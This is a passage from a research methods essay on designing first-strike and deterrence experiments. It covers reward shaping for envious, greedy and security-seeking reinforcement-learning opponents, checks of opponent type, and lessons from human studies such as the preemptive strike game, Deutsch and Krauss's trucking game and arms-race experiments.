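*U* = *R* − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*E*ᵢ − *E*ⱼ, 0)

The sums run over every other agent *j*, α is the weight on envy, and β is the weight on guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With two agents, on a step where agent *i* earns nothing, *U* = −5 × 2 = −10 if its smoothed reward is 2 and the other's is 4. If the smoothed rewards are reversed, *U* = −0.05 × 2 = −0.1.

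Groups of five guilty agents solved Clean Up, with two agents consistently doing most of the cleaning. Because guilty agents were easy to exploit, this worked only when most of the group was guilty. In Harvest, a single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, although the fines used up much of what the group earned.

Later researchers mostly revised what the agents compare. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with fairness and applied both to future rewards instead of past ones. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) replaced envy of income with an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers. Demir and colleagues measured each agent's earnings against its own best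 and worst so far, because agents with poorer opportunities would otherwise appear to be treated unfairly. Mohamed and colleagues hid agents' rewards from one another, so each agent estimated the others' rewards from what it would have earned in their place.

### Why an angle cannot set the type

At 0° the social term has no effect in the weighted sum, so the agent is self-interested. Whether it is greedy depends on the game's payoffs.

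Moving the angle away from zero doesn't help either. Suppose that both sides have the same payoffs, labelled as in the worked example, where *k* is the cost of a resisted attack. Write *t* for tan φ and divide the weighted sum by cos φ. The opponent then values the outcomes as follows:

- peace at 1 + *t*;
- a successful attack at *g* − *tl*;
- a surprise attack on itself at −*l* + *tg*;
- a resisted attack at −*k*(1 + *t*).

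Dividing by 1 + *t* sets peace back to 1 and leaves *k* unchanged. The opponent now behaves as if its gain and loss were

*g*′ = (*g* − *tl*) / (1 + *t*) and *l*′ = (*l* − *tg*) / (1 + *t*)

For any angle between −45° and 90°, the social term raises or lowers greed and fear by the same amount, so *g*′ − *l*′ = *g* − *l*. In the worked example, *g* − *l* is 1 for the greedy type and −3.5 for the security-seeking type, so no angle in this range turns one type into the other.

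At 30°, the greedy type's *g* falls from 1.5 to 0.77 and its *l* falls from 0.5 to −0.23. It no longer prefers to attack, but it also no longer minds being robbed, so a firm defender could not frighten it. An experimenter who used it as the security-seeking opponent would find no spiral failures and might conclude that firmness is harmless.

A negative angle raises both numbers and adds spite, a wish to see the other lose. In the games of McKee and colleagues, firing the beam reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. With five players, one shot lowers the mean reward of the other four by 12.5. Under the weighted sum, an agent whose angle is below about −4.6° gains from shooting anyone, because tan 4.6° is about 1/12.5. A greedy agent has no reason to fire unless it can collect something afterwards.

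Madhushani and colleagues saw spite during training. In one of their games, eating an orange mushroom lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 and destroys some of the red mushrooms, which reward any agent that eats them. Agents with low or negative angles ate orange mushrooms as well as red ones.

In some tasks, neither side can benefit by making the other worse off. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) measured the angle live in traffic encounters, where both reward terms were always positive, and never obtained a negative value.

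### Why envy can pass for fear

Inequity aversion does better at first. With the same symmetric payoffs, guilt lowers the gain from a successful attack to *g* − β(*g* + *l*), and envy raises the loss from a surprise attack to *l* + α(*g* + *l*). The payoffs for peace and a resisted attack don't change, because both outcomes leave the two sides equal. Setting α = 1.75 and β = 0.5 for the greedy type lowers its *g* to 0.5 and raises its *l* to 4, the same values as the security-seeking type.

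The match breaks down as soon as the defender is richer. If the defender has a head start of 1, and the opponent knows that the defender will never strike first and will resist with probability 0.1, restraint is worth 1 − 1.75 = −0.75 to the opponent. A successful attack leaves the opponent ahead by 1 and is worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, while a resisted one leaves it behind by 1 and is worth −0.5 − 1.75 = −2.25. Attacking is therefore worth 0.675 on average, so the opponent attacks a neighbour it knows to be harmless. It would have left that neighbour alone if they had started equal.

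The formula does not include the other agent's intentions. In the earlier two-agent case, the envious agent had 2 and the other had 4. Firing the beam would leave them with 1 and −46 and raise *U* from −10 to −3.35, although the envious agent would gain nothing and the other had done nothing except get ahead. Hughes and colleagues observed this behavior in a small test. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious ones did, for no material gain.

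The same thing happens in larger games. Demir and colleagues gave agents a target of 45° in a version of Harvest where apples were worth three times as much to half the agents as to the rest. The low earners and high earners fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play, which suggests that the low earners were aiming at them. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity-averse agents that could see each other's true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's return was −1,935.

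An envious opponent could ruin a crossover experiment. Walls and weapons may let a firm defender keep more of its harvest, and the opponent would then attack it for being rich. The log would look like a spiral failure even though the opponent never took the defender to be hostile.

### Putting a weight on losses

A more direct method is to split the opponent's reward by where each part comes from:

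*U* = *H* + *G* × *S* − *L* × *X* − *C*

*H* is what the opponent harvests, *S* what it seizes from others, *X* what others take from it or destroy, and *C* the cost of fighting. *G* is the weight on seizing and *L* the weight on losing its own holdings. In the worked example, the experimenter sets *G* = 0.5 and *L* = 4 for the security-seeking opponent, and *G* = 1.5 and *L* = 0.5 for the greedy one. If each harvests 1 unit and then loses 1 to a raid, the step is worth −3 to the security-seeking opponent and 0.5 to the greedy one. *G* and *L* equal *g* and *l* exactly only in a simple game where a round of peace yields 1, a raid moves one unit, and neither side harvests during a raid.

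The idea is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) explains that, under this theory, people judge a reward against a reference value and see anything below it as a loss. In the formula above, the reference is what the opponent already holds. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) put a loss-aversion factor into the rewards of separately learning agents to reproduce human behaviour in a coordination game.

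Multiplying every negative reward by the same number would be a mistake here because it would also increase the penalty for fighting. That raises *k*, and a high enough *k* makes firmness deter both types. Scaling up losses also worked poorly in one finance study. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) multiplied a trading agent's losses by 1.5 to 3. The smaller multipliers did not consistently help, and the larger ones made returns worse. The suggested explanations are that the agent may avoid trading altogether or start gambling when it faces a certain loss.

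A security-seeking opponent could become passive in a similar way. If harvesting a unit earns a reward of 1 and losing it carries a penalty of 4, harvesting raises the opponent's expected reward only while the chance of losing the unit is below one in four. When the risk is higher, the opponent may learn to own nothing, and then it has no losses to fear. Giving it holdings at the start of each episode prevents this.

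*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning needs fundamental changes to handle the full theory, which also distorts probabilities. Putting a constant weight on one kind of event requires no such changes, because the agent still maximises an ordinary sum of rewards.

The experimenter should still measure the resulting *g* and *l*, since a raid in a grid world also takes time and travel and means missed harvests. The method of Guo and colleagues adapts well. They mixed different numbers of cooperators, trained on a shared reward, with defectors, trained on individual rewards, and recorded the average payoffs over 30 episodes. The payoffs gave agents a reason to defect out of fear in most of their games and out of greed in Clean Up. For a crossover experiment, the experimenter can pair a peaceful and a raiding policy in all four combinations and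 record the opponent's own weighted reward for peace, a successful attack, suffering an attack and mutual conflict.

### Scripted, trained and population-trained opponents

Two opponents with identical rewards can still behave differently because they learned among different partners. In their stag hunt, Madhushani and colleagues first trained a group of selfish agents, which learned to defect. They then froze the group's policies and trained a selfish newcomer against them, and it learned to defect against everyone. An identical newcomer, trained against a frozen group with social value orientation angles from −15° to 75°, learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Someone who saw only the first newcomer might attribute its defection to greed, when it came from training only with defectors.

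In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer defected against everyone, whichever group it trained with. The mixed group contained only unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and defecting was the best reply to both. A greedy opponent will likewise learn to ignore firmness unless it trains with defenders that resist often enough to make attacking unprofitable.

| Opponent | Control | Realism | Main danger |
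|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Complete control of conduct | Low: it responds to posture only as its rules dictate | The experimenter writes in the result |
| Trained against one defender | Good control of reward and experience | Moderate: it learns its own response | It exploits the habits of that defender |
| Trained in a population | Good control of reward, weaker control of experience | Higher: it learns from many kinds of partner | The mix of partners changes its conduct |

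For the main runs, the third kind is usually the best choice, provided that both types of opponent train with the same mix of defenders. The experimenter should keep some defenders out of training for the final test. This takes more computing than training a single pair, but training has become faster. Guo and colleagues report that their software trains for a billion steps of a simple game in under three hours, compared with about 150 to 1,300 hours with older tools.

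For language-model agents, an experimenter can simply write the aims into the prompt, but they need the same checks.

### Checking the type

The checks test whether an opponent attacks a harmless target, and whether it still attacks when it is safe itself. They are adapted from a game used in experiments with people, in which only one player can attack. In the first two tests in the table, the defender cannot strike. In the last two, the opponent expects the defender to strike with probability 0.4, and attacking disarms the defender but yields no goods.

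| Test | Security-seeking | Greedy | What an unexpected attack suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless defender that gives way, with goods to take | Restraint | Attack | *G* is too high, or the opponent attacks out of habit |
| Harmless defender; attack destroys its goods at a small cost to the opponent | Restraint | Restraint | Spite or envy |
| Dangerous defender; opponent can lose its holdings | Attack | Restraint | *L* is too high for a greedy type |
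| Dangerous defender; opponent cannot lose anything | Restraint | Restraint | It attacks armed agents regardless of danger |

In the worked example, restraint against the dangerous defender gives the security-seeking opponent a payoff of −1 and the greedy one 0.4, while attacking gives both 0. Without the third test, an agent that never attacks anyone would pass as security-seeking.

In the second test, the defender should sometimes be richer than the opponent and sometimes poorer. A spiteful opponent will attack in both cases, and an envious one will attack only when the defender is richer.

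An agent may not behave as its parameters specify. McKee and colleagues compared each agent's target angle with the angles it obtained, and found that agents with higher targets got more generous divisions but acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) estimates from behaviour how much an agent cares about others, on a scale from −1 (it values harming others as much as its own welfare) to 1 (it values their welfare as much as its own). Both opponent types should score close to zero. The method assumes that agents act near-optimally, so a badly trained opponent could get a misleading score.

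The opponent also needs some experience of these situations, because an agent that has never met a harmless defender may respond to one arbitrarily. Both types of opponent should face the four tests equally often during training. The experimenter should then freeze their policies and run the tests before the main experiment. Opponents that fail can be trained further or excluded, under a rule fixed in advance. The rule must not depend on how opponents respond to firm and conciliatory defenders, since keeping only those that respond as predicted would build the crossover into the results.

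## Removing fear or greed in first-strike experiments with people

Researchers who study first strikes among people change the rules of a game, because they cannot set a participant's aims the way an experimenter sets an agent's reward. They take away the other side's ability to strike, or let attackers keep what they would otherwise destroy, and count how many people still attack.

### The preemptive strike game

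*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the game that most of this work uses. Two strangers at separate computers each receive 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. They play only once.

- If neither presses, both keep 1,500 yen.
- If one presses, that player pays 100 yen and the other loses 1,000.
- If both press, only the faster press counts. The slower player loses 1,000 yen and cannot retaliate.

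A successful striker ends up with 1,400 yen, which is less than peace would have paid, so a player who cares only about money is security-seeking by design. Such a player would strike only if they suspected that the other player would strike first.

Even a modest suspicion that the other player will press can make pressing the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the other player presses, and suppose that each is equally likely to be faster. Waiting has an expected payoff of 1,500 − 1,000*p*. Pressing yields 1,400 against a player who waits and an average of 950 against one who presses, so its expected payoff is 1,400 − 450*p*. Pressing has the higher expected payoff once *p* exceeds 2/11, about 18%.

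Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that the game is therefore close to a stag hunt. If both players wait, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both press.

### Taking away one side's button

About half of the 32 people who played this version pressed the button. In a second condition, Simunovic and colleagues gave only one player in each pair a button. One of the 26 people who could strike without risk of being struck did so.

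The payoffs were the same in both conditions, but in the one-sided version the player with the button was certain to keep 1,500 yen by waiting, and so had no reason to press out of fear. The player had nothing to gain by pressing either, because it cost 100 yen. The remaining explanations for a strike are spite (the striker finished 900 yen ahead of the victim), curiosity or a misunderstanding of the rules. The difference in strike rates between the two conditions estimates how much of the striking depends on the other side's ability to strike.

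If people refuse to hit someone defenceless but still enjoy beating an armed rival, the estimate from the one-sided condition understates the spite in the two-sided one. A second button helps separate the motives. The blue button costs both players the same small amount and disables further attacks, so it suits someone who wants safety, while the red one suits someone who wants to do harm.

Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran both checks with 140 Chinese students. When both players could strike, 56.5% pressed the red button. When only one could, 32.4% still did, far above 1 in 26. The instructions may partly explain this, because they asked players to protect their capital and described the red button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. If the one-sided players read the same description, it described a danger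 that did not exist.

The students then played again with the blue button added:

| Condition | Red button | Blue button | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players could strike | 13.0% | 46.4% | 40.6% |
| Only one player could strike | 16.9% | 11.3% | 71.8% |

People now pressed the red button about equally often in both conditions, and the threat almost entirely affected how often they pressed the blue one. That supports the fear explanation, but roughly one person in seven still chose to do harm when a gentler way to be safe was available. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) found a similar figure among 1,153 Japanese participants after removing the time limit and adding a button that blocked attacks for the same price as attacking. About 13% attacked, between 42% and 48% defended, and the rest did nothing. So fear probably does not explain every attack, and an experimenter should measure the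 unexplained share in each new setting.

### A replication with smaller losses

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), 176 students at Hokkaido University played the two-sided game with 1,000 yen each. Striking cost 100 yen, and a player who was struck lost 500 yen. The researchers first divided the students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then paired each student with a member of the same group or the other one. In both cases, 17 of 88 students (19.3%) attacked. The original experimenters had also found little difference with such groups, with 32% attacking outsiders and 29% attacking members of their own group.

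The replication had no one-sided condition, so its evidence about motives comes from a questionnaire after the game. Students who pressed rated their earlier worry that the partner would press first at 5.47 on a seven-point scale, against 3.72 for those who did not. When asked how satisfied they would be with each outcome, 157 of the 176 students preferred mutual restraint to a successful strike. Of the 34 attackers, half preferred mutual restraint, 12 were indifferent, and five preferred the successful strike. Someone who does not mind losing 100 yen needs very little fear to press. The students also answered after learning how the game had ended, so some may have been justifying what they did.

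The researchers suggest that fewer people attacked than in 2013 because they had less to lose. This fits the payoffs, since pressing pays only when *p* is above one third. The same reasoning does not explain the results of Mifune and colleagues. Their players started with 500 yen and lost 400 if struck, which raises the threshold to 40%, yet about 40% of individuals facing another individual attacked. Comparing attack rates across studies is unreliable, and the 2017 researchers recommend varying the size of the loss within a single experiment.

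Nationality made more difference than groups based on painting preferences. In *War or Peace?* (2017), 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played the game against anonymous partners identified only by a national flag. Chinese students attacked Japanese partners 20 percentage points more often than Chinese ones, and Japanese students attacked Chinese partners 25 points more often than Japanese ones. Both groups also expected more attacks from each other than from their compatriots. American students expected attacks at about the same rate whatever their partner's nationality, and their own attack rate also varied little.

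Most attackers in each country switched to a blue button when offered one, but Chinese and Japanese students were less willing to switch when facing each other than when facing Americans. The flag seems to have affected how much people wanted to do harm as well as how much harm they expected, so national labels are not a clean way to raise attributed hostility alone.

### Removing the threat between groups

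Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, studied conflicts between groups and varied whether participants saw their own group as on the offensive or the defensive side. The wish to protect the group led people to retaliate and to strike first against groups that posed a potential threat. When the experimenters removed the threat, aggression fell substantially and the result was "full peace".

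An earlier design removed fear by taking away the other group's decision. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, noted that this removes both the other group's ability to do harm and any intention to do it. In their experiment, the other group still made a decision, but it had no effect.

Their 973 participants were supporters of the US Democratic Party who played in groups of three against groups of Republicans. Each had 100 units to keep, spend on helping their own group, or spend on helping their own group while harming the other. The harmful option cost no more than the one that only helped. Participants knew that the Republicans' attempts to harm them would take effect only half the time, and they made one choice for the case where the attempts took effect and another for the case where they did not.

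On average, participants spent 22.5 units on harm when the threat was real and 16.6 when it was not, so removing the threat cut aggression by about a quarter but did not end it. Beliefs mattered only when the threat was real. People who expected a lot of harm from the Republicans (one standard deviation above the average) then spent about 25 units on harming them, compared with 20 for people who expected little. Without a real threat, the difference was under two units and not statistically significant. Someone can think a neighbour hostile and still leave it alone if it can do no damage, so beliefs about hostility should predict attacks only when the defender can strike.

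### Gain, fear and uncertainty as separate triggers

The preemptive strike game has no treatment in which attacking is profitable, but *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) includes one. Its 310 participants at the University of California, Irvine, first earned $10 each by adding numbers, so that the money would feel like their own. In the baseline, one member of each pair, the sender, could pay $1 to destroy between $1 and $10 of the other's money. Each of the other treatments changed one part of this design.

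| Treatment | Change from the baseline | Participants who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 3 of 43 (7%) |
| Fear | Both players could destroy money, choosing at the same time | 10 of 56 (18%) |
| Uncertainty | Chance could also destroy the receiver's money, and the receiver did not learn the cause | 8 of 41 (20%) |
| Incentive | The sender kept whatever they took | 31 of 43 (72%) |

The incentive result is the only clear one. The difference from the baseline was borderline for fear (*p* = 0.056) and for uncertainty (*p* = 0.044). Caldara and colleagues warn against ranking the triggers, because the attack rates could depend on the amounts and probabilities they chose. The treatments changed how often people attacked, but those who attacked destroyed or took about $6 on average in every treatment.

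The fear treatment may also have had a smaller effect than the preemptive strike game because attacking offered no protection. Destroying the other player's money did not stop that player from destroying yours, so people who attacked out of fear were taking revenge in advance. The uncertainty treatment is even further from a spiral, because the sender was in no danger and only the receiver was unsure what had happened. Senders probably attacked more because the receiver could not tell whether a loss was deliberate or due to chance.

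### Attacker-defender contests

The victim's willingness to fight back plays almost no part in the games above, but it is central to the attacker-defender contest, which De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021) review in *Political games of attack and defence*. The experimenter assigns one player to attack and the other to defend. Each receives the same endowment, often 10 units, and secretly decides how much to spend on the contest. If the attacker spends more, it takes everything the defender has not spent. Otherwise, each keeps what it has left. Neither gets back what it spent.

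An attacker that spends 3 against a defender that spends 2 keeps its remaining 7 and takes the defender's remaining 8, so it finishes with 15 and the defender with nothing. If the defender had spent 4, the attacker would have finished with 7, less than the 10 it would have kept by staying out. The attacker's decision therefore depends on how much resistance it expects, which is close to perceived resolve.

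No fixed choice is best for either side, because each wants to be unpredictable. In theory the attacker should stay out a little over a third of the time, and with 10 units neither side should ever spend more than 6, but people in laboratories often spend more. They attack less often than they defend, attackers win about 30% of the time, and the fighting destroys about 40% of what the two sides could have had between them. De Dreu and colleagues attribute the overspending partly to attackers being too optimistic about winning and defenders being too pessimistic about the attacker's intentions.

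Assigning the roles of attacker and defender lets the experimenter rule out fear as the attacker's motive, because the defender has no way to attack. But for the same reason, an attacker-defender contest on its own cannot produce a spiral failure.

### What carries over to learning agents

The one-sided condition is the most useful part to copy. The experimenter makes the defender's weapons harmless but leaves them visible, because hiding them would also change the defender's posture. The cost of striking and the damage a strike does stay the same.

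People learn from the instructions that the other player has no button, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn this from experience. An agent trained only against armed defenders may keep attacking a harmless one out of habit, which would look like spite. Training a separate agent for each condition does not solve the problem, because the experimenter would then be comparing two different agents. It is better to train one agent on both kinds of episode, with a signal in its observations that shows whether the defender's weapons work, and then compare its frozen policy across the two. Some defenders must strike first during training, because otherwise the agent has no reason to learn fear and disabling the weapons will not change its behavior.

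Experiments with learning agents could borrow two smaller practices from the 2017 replication. Its instructions avoided words such as "attack", "defense" and "opponent", which matters at least as much for a language model trained on thousands of accounts of wars. Players could also press the button at any time in the first ten seconds of the game, even if their partner had already pressed, so the researchers could count people who tried to strike but were too slow. A grid-world experiment can do the same by logging attempted strikes as well as successful ones.

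Human attack rates do not carry over to learning agents. In *War or Peace?*, the students' average expectations of being attacked ranged from 34% to 62%, well above the 18% to 25% at which attacking starts to give the higher expected payoff in that game. Even so, people often attacked less than they expected others to. An agent that held the same beliefs and maximised its reward would attack every time.

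Some influences on people's decisions to strike have no counterpart in a learning agent. Liu and colleagues measured fear and hope and found that fear was associated with more strikes. In *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females*, a dose of the hormone made people strike more. When stakes are small, a person may also spend 100 yen, about 90 cents at the time, out of boredom. People play these games once, with expectations from the rest of their lives, whereas a learning agent gets its expectations from thousands of rounds of training. If both agents begin by pressing at random half the time, each faces a *p* of 0.5, and even an agent rewarded only for keeping its money will learn to strike.

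### The missing test of perceived weakness

These experiments test fear much better than they test perceived weakness. In the preemptive strike game, nobody can gain by attacking and the victim cannot resist, so there is no greedy player and no resolve to misjudge. The incentive treatment of Caldara and colleagues gives the sender plenty of reason to be greedy, but the receiver is helpless and the sender knows it, so taking the money involves no misreading. Attackers in a contest must guess how hard the defender will fight, but both sides choose at the same time, and the defender has made no earlier concession that the attacker could take for weakness.

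Experiments on arms races and reassurance come closer, because players can respond to what the other side has already done. A direct test would need only a few changes to the incentive treatment. Suppose that a successful attack gains the sender $10, a resisted one costs $5, and a program playing the receiver resists with probability 0.7. Attacking then loses $0.50 on average. Before the sender decides, the program either gives up a disputed dollar or refuses to, but its chance of resisting stays the same. If the concession leads the sender to estimate that chance at 0.1, attacking seems to be worth $8.50. A rise in attacks after the concession would be evidence of a deterrence failure if it disappears when the experimenter tells senders the true chance of resistance.

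## Varying threats, arms and reassurance

In the worked example, a firm posture changed only the opponent's beliefs about the defender. That is hard to do in practice, because arming may also make the defender harder to rob or more dangerous to its neighbors. An opponent can respond to those changes without misreading the defender. Researchers have varied threats, weapons and concessions in experiments with people since 1960, but most of their treatments changed several things at once.

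### Gates on a one-lane road

In Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss's trucking game, published in 1960, pairs of women ran two imaginary haulage companies, Acme and Bolt. Under the rules described in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus 1 cent for every second the trip took. The main road was only wide enough for one truck, so when the trucks met, one had to back up. Each player could take a long, winding road instead, but lost 10 cents on every trip that way.

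Some pairs had no gates, some had a gate that only Acme could use to close the main road, and some had a gate for each player. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road and made a profit on average. When only Acme had a gate, both players earned less, although Acme did better than Bolt. Pairs with two gates lost the most, because they got into standoffs that stopped both trucks.

According to Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, the experiment assumes that people whose interests conflict will use a threat if they have one, and that the person threatened will see hostility and then threaten back or refuse to yield. That is close to a spiral, and the earnings fit it. When Deutsch and Krauss repeated the game and let players talk to each other, the gates still did so much damage that talking did not help.

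In Deutsch and Krauss's trucking game, players could use a gate to block a truck as well as to threaten the other player. A minute behind a closed gate wiped out the whole profit on a delivery, so gates might have lowered earnings by making the players hostile or simply by delaying trucks. Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as communicating an intention to harm, but they varied which players had gates and let the players decide what to announce. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a condition in which players can announce that they will close a gate but cannot close it.

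Ramsey reports that by 1973 Deutsch no longer thought threats had to cause losses. Players in the early experiments probably saw them as illegitimate claims, but people may accept a threat from someone with higher status or greater need. Harold Kelley's research in 1965 also stressed legitimacy. In a crossover experiment, the firm defender should therefore threaten only to protect its own holdings. If it also claimed a shared road, opponents might resent the claim, and their attacks would be weak evidence of how they interpret defensive firmness.

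### Weapons the other side can count

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, came closer to separating possession from display. They paired 228 students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1, which worked from the next round on. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. A strike hurt the player with fewer rockets, even if that player had launched it. It wiped out their lottery earnings so far, cut their later lottery earnings to a tenth and took away their ability to strike. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, the strike did this to both players.

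| Treatment | Change | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Players saw each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Hidden | Players did not see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| Asymmetry | As Base, but one player started with half a rocket | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Trade | As Asymmetry, but the pair also bargained over AU$7 each round | 7 of 26 (27%) |

Rockets deterred attacks when both sides had the same number and knew it. In the Base treatment, nobody struck an equally armed opponent. Twelve pairs bought a rocket every round, which cost each player AU$12, and stayed at peace to the end. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead in rockets. In nine of those pairs, a player struck as soon as the gap opened, and in four more, a player struck later.

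Pairs with a wide gap in rockets could also stay peaceful. In seven of the nine peaceful Asymmetry pairs, the players were at least one and a half rockets apart. Of the 21 strikes in that treatment, 15 came when the gap was only half a rocket, which the weaker player could reverse with a single purchase.

Players in the Hidden treatment spent about as much on rockets as those in Base (AU$7.60 on average, against AU$7.22). One player got ahead in 16 of the Hidden pairs, and none of those pairs had a strike. So hiding the weapons without reducing them removed most of the violence.

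The experiment does not show that the sight of rockets frightened people into striking, because hiding the rockets removed information about how an attack would turn out as well as about what the other side might do. Players who could see that they were ahead knew that a strike would succeed, whereas in the Hidden treatment a strike might destroy the striker.

Growing arsenals also gave players a financial motive to strike, though fear seems the natural explanation because a strike earned nothing. A player who expected to keep matching an opponent until the end would spend another AU$11 from round 2 on, and could avoid this with a strike costing AU$1.50. Six of the 13 Base strikes came in round 2. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this motive, which doesn't require a player to misread the opponent.

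The University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai Quek* page summarises other laboratory experiments with similar results. Conflict rose sharply when power was shifting and the players could not commit to peace, while giving them private information made no significant difference. An experimenter who wants to isolate misreadings should therefore fix the defender's arms for the whole episode and study growing arms in a separate experiment on arms races.

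### The price of matching an aggressor

Unlike players in the rocket game, the players in Benard, Berg and Mize's *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* could profit by taking what the other had. Two players competed for 50 points. If one challenged and the other deferred, the challenger took all 50. If both deferred, each got 15. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100.

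Players could also pay to raise their power for one round. According to the instructions, equally powerful players each had a 50% chance of winning a fight, and a more powerful player had a 75% chance. Participants believed that they were playing against other people in the room, but a computer played all five of their partners. Two partners always challenged, two always deferred, and one did some of each.

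The researchers expected aggression to deter people when extra power was expensive and to provoke them when extra power was cheap. They ran two studies and analyzed data from 109 students in the first and 83 in the second.

| Price of extra power | Challenged a partner that had deferred last time | Challenged a partner that had challenged last time |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points (first study) | 58% | 46% |
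| 25 points (first study) | 73% | 70% |
| 25 points (second study) | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points (second study) | 85% | 70% |

People challenged aggressive partners less often than deferential ones at the highest and lowest prices of power. The difference was not significant at 25 points, and aggression never provoked more challenges than deference. Further analysis suggested that the difference at 10 points arose mainly because the low price of power made people more willing to challenge deferential partners. The two percentages alone could therefore make aggression look like a stronger deterrent than it was. Comparing both kinds of partner with a neutral defender would help separate the two effects, which is another reason to include one.

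The payoffs also suggest that learning agents would respond much more strongly than people did. Fighting an equally powerful partner is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 points on average, and deferring is worth 0. A power advantage raises the value of fighting to 12.5 points, before subtracting the price of power. So even when a partner that always fights back has not bought power, challenging it gains points only at the 10-point price, where the gain is 2.5 points. People challenged such partners about half the time or more. An agent that had learned the payoffs well would hardly ever do so at the higher prices.

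An experimenter has to decide whether the opponent may arm in reply, and how much payoff it gives up by arming. If it cannot arm, it can respond to a firm defender only by attacking or holding back, which keeps the test simple. If it can, arming has to reduce its payoff by the same amount for both opponent types and all postures. Benard and colleagues' aggressive partners would make poor firm defenders because they challenged whether or not anyone had provoked them, so a participant who expected a fight from one of them was right.

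### How large a concession has to be

A conciliatory player must decide how much to concede. Any player can make a tiny concession, including a hostile one who wants to look friendly, while a large concession may frighten off sincere players. Yoder and Haynes used their two-round game to test Kydd's claim that some size in between always works.

They varied the stakes of the first round through a multiplier, α, which ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the stakes of the second round. They also told players the chance that a partner was benign: one third, one half or two thirds. Call this *t*, for trust. With the payoffs rounded to thirds of a dollar, the range in which a cooperative first move identifies benign players takes only a few lines to work out:

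- A hostile player who cooperates first gives up α/3, whatever the partner does. If the partner is benign and falls for it, exploiting them in the second round brings an extra 2/3. Pretending therefore pays when α is below 2*t*.
- A benign player who cooperates first gains α/3 if the partner is benign and loses α/3 if not. Recognising another benign player is worth a further 2/3 in the second round. Cooperating therefore pays when 2*t* is greater than α(1 − 2*t*).

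With *t* at one third, the signal separates benign from hostile players when α lies between 2/3 and 2. With *t* at two thirds, benign players should cooperate at any stakes, but hostile players stop pretending to be benign only when α exceeds 4/3. So the more players trust each other, the larger a concession must be to reveal a player's type.

The students followed this logic loosely. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But even at the best stakes, both players cooperated only a little over 40% of the time across all levels of trust. Mutual cooperation peaked at 54% when trust was highest, and when trust was lowest, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

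After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type, earning $0.50 for a correct guess, and reported their confidence. Yoder and Haynes looked at benign players who would have done better on average by cooperating first. When the partner cooperated, those who had defected raised their trust by 0.19, while those who had cooperated raised it by 0.25. The defectors also guessed the partner's type correctly less often (65% against 79%). Because the experimenters had assigned the types and recorded the beliefs, they could tell that many of these conflicts were between two players who both preferred peace, at least one of whom was too pessimistic.

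Another advantage of the design is that the concession changed beliefs without changing the next round's game. A player whose partner exploited their cooperation lost money in the first round but entered the second with the same options and payoffs. A defender that gives up land or dismantles a wall usually makes the next attack easier or more rewarding, so a greedy opponent may have good reason to attack again. To avoid this in a grid world, the defender can hand over food that the opponent eats at once, or give up a strip of land that neither side needs for defence. The experimenter should try concessions of several sizes, because a single size may fall outside the range in which the opponent has reason to pay attention to it.

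### Reassurance through argument

An alternative to changing the defender's behavior is to get the opponent to think harder about the reasons for it. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. It could backfire when people saw a threat to their own side's identity and goals.

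One plausible reason is that people who already think the other side is hostile will imagine a hostile plan when they try to take its perspective, which makes the threat more vivid. An instruction to consider the defender's point of view could have the same effect on a language-model agent. It also leaves the defender's posture unchanged and affects only how the agent interprets it, so an experimenter should test it as a separate treatment and not count it as reassurance.

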